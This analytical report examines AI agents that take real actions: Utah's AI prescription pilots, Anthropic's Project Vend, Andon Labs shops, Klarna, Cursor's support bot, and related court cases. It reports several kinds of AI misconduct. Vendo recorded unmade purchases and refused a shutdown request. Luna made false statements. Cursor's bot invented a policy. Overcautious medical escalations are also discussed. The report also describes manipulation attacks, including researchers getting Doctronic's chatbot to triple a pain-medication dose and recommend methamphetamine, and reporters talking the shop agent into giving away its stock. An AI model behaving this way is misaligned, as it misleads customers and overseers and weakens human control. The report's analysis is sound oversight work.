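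Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October. The office can extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time, but in late November its FAQ still listed Doctronic's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and mentioned no extension. Unless the office granted one, the waiver has ended and the ordinary rules on who may authorise a renewal apply again.

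### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

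| Of every 100 requests | Reviewer agreed with the agent | Reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 that the agent recommended for renewal | About 66 | About 6 needed more information |
| 28 that the agent escalated | About 19 | About 9 were overly cautious |

The second row assumes that all 28 escalations were clinical. If some had other causes, both of its figures would be lower.

The state also reported a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of the agent's recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information, and approved the renewal in most of them. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the agent recommended renewal but neither physician approved it.

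Counting either physician's approval can only raise the score. A second physician reviewing the 66 approved renewals might have questioned some of those too. The state attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to ordinary disagreement among reviewers, and its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, describe physicians agreeing with the agent as often as with each other. That comparison is useful, but two physicians who read the same interview can both miss something the patient forgot to mention.

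These percentages don't measure p, the chance that an action is wrong, because a physician may want a blood test when the renewal would do no harm, or agree to a renewal that is unsafe. Their precision is also unknown, because neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. An agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95% with 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% with 1,000.

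Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the company needs them to agree with the agent at a high rate before it can advance. They also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they had the same weakness as a refund approver who sees only the agent's summary. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could remove the conflict of interest, but outside reviewers who read only the same interviews would also be unable to see what the agent had missed.

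About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the agent and a clinician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as at most "minor-to-moderate". The lack of incidents is encouraging but is weak evidence for letting the agent work alone, because a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request.

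Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers also got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine. They used the company's public chatbot, and Utah's version has some separate safeguards. A fixed drug list would block a methamphetamine order whatever the chatbot wrote, but a patient could still get an ordinary drug renewed by hiding a side effect.

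The 9 overly cautious escalations will matter more once the agent can release renewals itself. In phase one, every patient waits for a physician. Later, patients like those 9 will still wait, while patients like the 72 it recommended for renewal will get their medicine straight away. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. But tuning could also release some of the 19 cases that needed a physician, and earlier results wouldn't show whether it had. The 250 reviews for each drug group should therefore start again after any such change.

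Utah's agreement requires monthly reports on how many renewals were accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each type of decision. The denial figures are useful because few deployers publish anything about actions that were wrongly held. But the reports don't show how long escalated patients waited or whether any ran out of medicine.

### The demand for suspension

In a letter on 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment. Without one, they wrote, patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

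The state refused the next day. The two agencies replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals. Alan Smith, the board's chair, later described the message to the Associated Press as "no, you don’t have a say in it". The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

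The state's reply relies on physician review, so it is convincing for phase one but much less convincing for the later phases, which would remove that review. The board could reasonably accept the first phase and still object to the plan.

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. The limit on renewals without a visit preserves some of these checkups, though how many depends on the limit for each drug.

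### What the agent can't see

The office addressed the clinical objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, which considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy dispensed. A health record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a hospital's recent decision to stop the drug. A patient may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since starting an antidepressant and may not mention it to a chatbot, though the diagnosis can affect whether the drug is still suitable.

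The office considered three options:

- Require either the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment before the agent may renew.
- Recommend the record or the appointment on the first or second visit, and note the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended the second, less strict option. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot might help most. The office also noted that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Covering doctors clear queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation.

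The memorandum acknowledges limits to that comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. An up-to-date record also matters most in treating long-term illness, which is all Doctronic does in the pilot.

One part of the office's argument is weaker. It reasoned that mandatory records would add little because the drugs most sensitive to recent test results were already excluded from the list. Yet in the same document, it proposes that patients on three drugs that prevent clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) have current laboratory values on file before Doctronic releases a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test. This would in effect make records mandatory for these four drugs. Mandatory records would make sense for the other riskier drugs too, while recommending them is enough for low-risk drugs such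 as hay fever tablets.

Under the proposals, before each renewal of the three clot-preventing drugs, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that. The agent could never renew a short, tapering course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. These checks are better than a single confidence threshold because each one targets a known way the drug can cause harm.

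Doctronic replies to its critics that patients also die when they miss their medication. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The office cites the same number of deaths in its memorandum and argues that any safety analysis must count the harm that better access would prevent.

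That principle is right, and it is why the cost rule includes H. But the national figure shows little about this pilot. Taken at face value, 30% of 125,000 deaths is 37,500, but Pavelle's friction includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a $4 renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. People who seek out an AI renewal service may also be more diligent than people who stop taking their pills. To support the claim, Utah would have to compare how many days users of the service and similar patients go without medicine. The state acknowledges on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, and it has scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. So far it has only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists.

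### Who answers for a wrong renewal

According to the office's FAQ, every prescription in the pilots goes out under a physician's name and licence. Before enrolling patients, the company must buy insurance against malpractice claims involving AI, or self-insure. It may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of use, and patients keep their usual right to sue.

Doctronic's terms were very different when the pilot began. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised them in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to TechTarget, Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if the agent's errors injured patients. Stanford Law School's summary notes that the terms disclaimed liability for the system, and the May memorandum quotes the clause, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The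 terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200, a tenth of the harm assumed for a wrong renewal in the earlier example.

The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and the state's slides for the medical board list updated liability terms among the changes to the pilot. Mello had also objected to the thin evidence before launch and the lack of plans for independent evaluation or published results. The state has since published the five-month figures and begun an outside evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The criticism seems to have led to these changes, although patients who enrolled in the first months did so under the old terms.

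In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the agent. The promise covers physicians who serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. These physicians remain liable, since a patient can still sue them, but they are much less accountable to the state. The FAQ, however, describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched".

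There is a case for the waiver, since disciplining physicians for orders they never saw would make them moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. But the waiver also gives the named physician less professional reason to object when the agent's rules look unsafe, and such objections are one of the main things that physician could contribute.

Once physicians stop reviewing each renewal, their control has to come from the agent's rules. The FAQ allows a physician to approve a refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A physician has real control over the agent's renewals if they wrote the protocol, choose which cases to sample and can halt the agent, but almost none if they only put their name on the orders. At a sampling rate of 5% to 10%, physicians would not see 90% to 95% of renewals, and a monthly review could reach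 a 30-day renewal after the patient had taken the last pill. Oskowitz hopes doctors will eventually manage thousands more patients than they do today, which would put each doctor's name on far more orders.

The pharmacist would then be the only professional to handle every order before the patient gets the drug. The agreement requires Doctronic to label the agent's renewals for pharmacists, who can send any of them to a Doctronic physician. This is a useful check, but a pharmacist who sees only the order and the dispensing history can't tell whether the agent asked the right questions. If neither the pharmacist nor the named physician can see the interview or change the rules, Doctronic should be accountable for the errors, because it controls both.

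### The later pilots

Utah has since approved four more clinical pilots. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses an agent to refill drugs such as antidepressants for stable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy among the agent's triggers for immediate review by a clinician. August AI will authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. Neither pilot had begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

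Nolla Health's pilot goes further by having its agent write first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne submit facial images and answer questions, and the agent selects from approved topical treatments but can't prescribe pills. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

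| Pilot | Review before release | To advance | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Every renewal, until the drug group reaches 250 | Office's approval; no pass mark in the agreement | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement, then 99% | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples |
| Nolla | Every prescription in the first stage, by two physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

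TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives Legion's pass marks, and the office's FAQ gives Nolla's stages. ASCO AI in Oncology describes Nolla's stages differently. In its account, one physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, prescriptions for the next 500 are reviewed daily after they are issued, and weekly samples are reviewed from then on.

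Doctronic's 91% would miss the first threshold in both of the other pilots, and its 97% would still miss Legion's. This doesn't prove its agent is worse, because the patients, drugs and ways of counting disagreement may differ. If competent physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time, the easiest way for a company to meet a 98% threshold could be to accept only simple cases or use reviewers who defer to the agent. An agreement rate doesn't measure whether reviewers are really checking, but planting known errors among the cases would test this.

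Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops is harder to meet just because reviewing physicians defer to the agent, since anyone can check whether a patient was 17 or pregnant. In care pathway pilots such as Nolla's, the company must also report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, which immediately pauses the agent's independent prescribing and restores physician review of every case. Patients can get a free consultation with a physician at any hour, which limits the harm if the agent wrongly refuses a prescription.

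The remedies clause in Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves remedies only for people "physically harmed" by the technology, while Doctronic's covers any individual harmed. A patient with only a financial loss may well still have a claim, because other laws apply to Nolla unless the agreement waives them, but the clause doesn't expressly protect that claim. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke has asked whether Nolla's system needed federal clearance as a medical device.

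Stricter safeguards for first prescriptions make some sense because a renewal continues a clinician's earlier choice. But a wrongly renewed blood thinner usually does far more harm than a wrong acne cream. According to its FAQ, the office is less willing to test an AI when the harm from a wrong answer is greater and harder to undo. By that standard, Doctronic's blood thinner renewals should have safeguards at least as strict as those for Nolla's creams, with a second physician, a published pass mark and an automatic return to full review after a serious injury.

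## Deployment in customer service and business spending

Doctronic has to report its denials and disagreements to the state of Utah. Outside medicine, companies that build or use agents mostly choose what to publish. The broadest data come from a February 2026 study of agent autonomy by Anthropic, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude used the context of each call to judge how risky the call was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it.

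By that count, 73% of the calls had a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. A human can also be involved without approving the action. However, the figure may miss some human reviews, because Anthropic can't see those that happen later in a customer's own systems.

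The share of tasks with an irreversible step can be higher than 0.8%, because one task can take many calls. If a task takes ten calls and at most one is irreversible, 0.8% of calls means an irreversible step in about one task in 12. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. A refund desk would almost certainly have a higher share of irreversible actions.

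A human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is less practical.

### How approval habits change

Anthropic studied approval habits in Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in as they gain experience.

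That reading is reasonable, but the comparison covers only people who signed up since late September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was using the product several times a day. These users may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Anthropic also argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The cost rule supports this for small refunds. However, Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence on interruptions comes from programming, where people can test the work before releasing it. That evidence may not apply to a bank transfer that takes a second, which nobody can interrupt.

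A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. It builds on the earlier measures but doesn't update the figures for other kinds of agent.

Some companies instead set approval by type of action. Sacra's *Autonomy Boundary*, an investor research report, describes how the online marketplace Whop uses Anthropic's office agent, Cowork. After a week of spot checks, staff let it update spreadsheets and post internal summaries. For emails to partners, compliance work and money movement, Cowork only drafts or recommends. A named person makes the decision, which adds some delay to the actions that are hardest to reverse.

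### Project Vend: a shop with an AI supervisor

Anthropic also ran its own agent with real money. In Project Vend, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. Claudius took requests from staff over the messaging service Slack, found suppliers and set prices. The shop's full history would not fit in its context window, so Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes on things such as balances and expected cash flow.

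The first phase lost money. Claudius gave discounts freely, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the changes in the second phase.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7) | No separate figure |
| Purchase cost always visible for each item | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate figure |
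| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Less risk of customers not paying; no separate figure |
| No access to a payment interface | Claudius had to check with a person before buying |
| Compulsory research before quoting a price or delivery time | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic quotes |
| A supervising agent | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half; refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
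| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |

The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic made many changes and kept adjusting them, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The company thinks the compulsory research was among the most useful. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have helped the shop regardless of its procedures.

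The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was a weak check on Claudius. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but that was only about one in nine. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. In one message about a $15,000 revenue target, Seymour Cash also miscalculated the amount still needed by $63.55.

The fall in discounts is less impressive because refunds and credits rose. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, for a total of $300. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the total rises to $340. Anthropic doesn't publish the real totals, but it says the shop may have become profitable in spite of its supervisor. A limit on discounts alone could cause the same shift, so a deployer should set a single limit on the total the agent can give away.

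People still had to catch the more unusual mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. In both cases, a colleague who happened to know the rule stopped the mistake.

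Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run their own test, and the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Neither test measured how often the system wrongly held up an action. Anthropic doesn't say how many of Seymour Cash's refusals were justified, or how many customers gave up because of the longer waits.

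### Bigger shops and bigger budgets

Andon Labs later gave agents whole shops and cafés to run. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Agents have done much worse outside vending. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna stocked so many candles that they dominate The Star's description of the shop in *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), and by September the shop was losing money. No single box of candles is a large purchase, so a limit on each order would not have stopped Luna from buying so many.

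Luna also manages people. The OECD's incident summary, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements about what the shop had done and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's account. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written and forgotten.

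The dismissal may well have been fair, but a manager who forgets a policy can enforce it against one worker and overlook it for the next. Salle and colleagues found a similar loss of instructions in long coding runs. Andon Labs is accountable for the dismissal because it formally employs the workers. It also guarantees their pay, and it promised at the shop's launch that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone.

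Vendo, a purchasing agent from the same company, failed in a way that matters more for business spending. About 25 *Fortune* journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It handled attempts to trick it well, refusing requests for firearms and rejecting a forged letter on hotel stationery. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them. Lichtenberg writes that it then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time.

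The medical agents that wrote orders in a patient's note without placing them failed in the same way. As a similar remedy, a business can compare the agent's notes with the supplier's confirmations and the card statement.

One journalist also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. Refusing may be right when the request comes from an unverified customer, who shouldn't be able to close a business by asking. But the company needs its own way to stop an agent that works whether or not the agent complies, such as cancelling its card.

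Newer models have not made such agents profitable. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, giving every business $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a seller of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

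Few businesses make a profit in three days, so the losses alone don't show that the agents performed badly. But the ranking is a poor measure of the agents' judgment, because an agent does well over such a short period by hardly spending. The useful safeguard was the $1,000 budget, which capped each business's total spending.

### Klarna's support agent

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has one of the longest public records of an AI agent in customer service. In its first month in 2024, the agent had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. In an announcement carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Resolving a request took under two minutes, down from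 11.

These are Klarna's own figures, and they don't compare the agent and staff on the same kinds of cases. Many customers were asking simple questions, such as whether a payment had gone through. If the agent takes the easy questions and staff take the rest, the agent will look faster even if both would need the same time on the same case.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring so that customers could always reach a person. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of remote workers who choose their own hours, and hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced human agents.

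Klarna changed its mind about how much human support to offer, but the agent's share of the work stayed the same. In *Klarna CEO*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), Siemiatkowski rejected the many headlines that called the change a retreat from AI, and the numbers support him. The agent still handled two-thirds of chats, now did the work of about 800 people and had taken on harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. People were to handle the more complex problems.

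Klarna's figures are less consistent. It counted 2.3 million "conversations" in the agent's first month but 1.3 million "errands" a month a year later. That is about 3,300 conversations a month in 2024 and 1,600 errands a month in 2025 for each worker Klarna said the agent replaced. Either the work became harder or Klarna was counting different things. Klarna also reported the same 25% drop in repeat inquiries and the same comparison of two minutes with 11 after a year, which suggests it may have been repeating its launch figures.

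By November 2025, Klarna said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In the same report, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service, with AI for easy questions and people as a "VIP experience". Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna now recruits some of those people from its own customers, and that Siemiatkowski called satisfaction with them "through the roof". He also promised a person to everyone who wants one. That promise is consistent with the two-tier description only if "VIP" refers to the quality of the service, not to who qualifies for it. A customer whose account Klarna has wrongly blocked needs a person more than a loyal shopper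 does.

On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can handle returns and buy products for the customer, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Klarna's agent has answered questions quickly for two years, but that is weak evidence that an agent will buy the right product. The customer pays only when the product arrives, which should make a wrong purchase easier to put right.

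### A policy that didn't exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them asked customer support about it and got an email from "Sam", a bot. The email described the logouts as a deliberate security measure that limited each subscription to one device, according to eWeek. No such policy existed. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions after the email spread online, Fortune reported.

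An employee corrected the bot on Reddit three hours after the first post there, according to dev.ua. Co-founder Michael Truell then apologised and blamed a fault in how the software managed sessions. The company fixed the fault, promised refunds to affected users and began to label AI-written support replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. Cursor, the deployer, corrected the error itself, so the case did not need a ruling like the one against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice.

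The email was a wrong action and also caused a wrong hold, because it told customers they couldn't use something they had paid for. A spending limit can't catch such statements. Labelling AI replies warns customers to be careful but doesn't make the replies correct. A better gate would let the bot state a policy only if it can point to the written rule, and otherwise pass the question to a person. It would also have alerted an engineer to the login fault sooner.

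### Customers who give up

Cursor's users found the mistake because they compared their experiences in public. Someone whose request about a private bill is wrongly refused has nobody to compare answers with, and may pay it. Companies often measure support agents by containment, the share of contacts that end without involving staff. CX Today points out that a customer counted as contained may have given up or left with the problem unsolved.

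Suppose an AI agent closes 670 of 1,000 chats without human help, but 70 of those customers gave up without getting what they needed. The company can still report that AI handled 67% of chats. Those 70 customers also improve its figure for repeat inquiries, because they don't come back. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries could reflect better answers, more customers giving up, or both. Satisfaction scores help distinguish these explanations only if the customers who gave up also answer the survey.

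To count these wrong holds, a company has to contact a random sample of customers a few days after the agent closed their cases and check their answers against its records. In the example, the customer would have given up in about 21 of every 200 closed cases. The sample should include people who never asked for a human, since Cursor's customers had no reason to ask for one after reading in an official-looking email that the logouts were intentional.

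## Court and tribunal cases: who answered for the automated decision

Few people go to court over a refund, and law reports don't include customers who give up on a chatbot. But four disputes cover both kinds of error. An airline's chatbot gave false advice, trading programs made trades at absurd prices, and two health insurers allegedly let software refuse care. As far as the court papers show, none involved a language-model agent, so the judges were applying ordinary law to simpler software.

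### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot's wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada's actual policy ruled out applications after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

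Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Moffatt proved all five, and Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

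Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That wording is the tribunal's paraphrase, although some later accounts, including one by the advocacy group Better Markets, attribute it to the airline. Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible.

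Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Making a support bot link to the written rule, as suggested for Cursor's, isn't enough, because the bot can still contradict the rule, as Air Canada's did. The check also has to compare the answer with the rule's text.

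Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. That criticism is fair, since neither side had a lawyer and Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked. The airline also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

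Rivers also didn't say how much testing would count as reasonable care. A deployer with good test records could argue that a rare false answer isn't negligent. The decision leaves little room for that argument, though, because Rivers inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction on the website.

The chatbot only gave Moffatt information, and people handled the refund request. If the chatbot had paid Moffatt by mistake, the airline would have had to claim the money back, and the tribunal would have had to decide whether a company can reverse a payment made by its own software.

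### Quoine v. B2C2: trades that nobody decided to make

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that question in a cryptocurrency dispute. Quoine ran an exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange's list of offers gradually shrank. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the remaining offers that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

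That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software had found too few offers to work from and had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for roughly 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon (2020), in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, wrote for the majority that Quoine had broken its contract. The exchange's terms called a filled order "irreversible". A warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value" gave it no right to cancel them.

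Quoine's other main defence was mistake. A court in Singapore can set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side either knew, or should have known and took unfair advantage. But neither side knew that these trades were happening, so the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that.

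Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who programmed its software, had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and hadn't foreseen the chain of failures, so the defence failed. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

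Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". Mance thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He found the answer in B2C2's own reaction, as Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

Mance's test is probably the better one for language-model agents. The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent may respond differently to the same input, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found when identical requests produced different medical orders. No programmer chooses each price an agent sets. The developer that trained the model and the deployer that wrote its instructions may also know different things, and the court didn't say whose knowledge would count.

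One part of the majority's reasoning does suit long-running agents. Knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract is made, and it includes what the person running the software learns. If a company discovers on Tuesday that its purchasing agent is exploiting a supplier's pricing error and lets it continue until Friday, then for the later purchases it would have the knowledge that B2C2 lacked. Deliberately not looking at the logs may not protect the company, because Singapore's courts treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

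The majority also noted that the parties had chosen to trade through software without negotiating a right to review or confirm the results, and the court wouldn't add one afterwards. A deployer that wants to be able to reverse its agent's mistakes should therefore put a right to cancel in its terms and not assume that a customer or supplier will have to return the money.

A price ceiling would have been simpler. If the exchange had refused to buy at more than twice the last normal price, it would have blocked all 13 trades. But during a real price jump, the same ceiling could wrongly delay a sale or purchase needed to repay a loan.

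The judgment gives no sum for damages because the court had left them for a later stage. It binds only Singapore courts, and courts elsewhere could follow Mance's reasoned dissent instead.

### When software can bind a company

A company can be bound by a contract that no employee has seen. Menon relied on a 2007 English case in which insurers had let brokers use software that calculated quotes and issued policies. The court held that an insurer was bound by a policy the software generated, even if the insurer did not yet know about it, because it had invited brokers to make contracts that way. By the same reasoning, if a shop lets an AI agent offer to settle a complaint and the customer accepts, the shop will usually have to honour the settlement.

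That result doesn't require the AI to be an "agent" in the legal sense, meaning a person or organisation that acts for another and owes them duties. Better Markets quotes the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system "lacks capacity" to be an agent. The company that deploys the system is still responsible for what it does, much as the company would be for a ticket machine.

Under the agency law rule of apparent authority, a company can also be bound by an employee who exceeds their instructions, if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the employee had permission. The rule may not apply directly to software that can't be a legal agent, but a court can still ask whether the company's conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the software had permission.

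Suppose a shop's agent promises a customer a $300 credit for a broken washing machine, but the shop has secretly limited the agent to credits of $100. The shop would probably still have to honor the promise, because the customer had no reason to doubt it. A customer who talks the agent into selling a $2,000 machine for $1 would have a much weaker claim.

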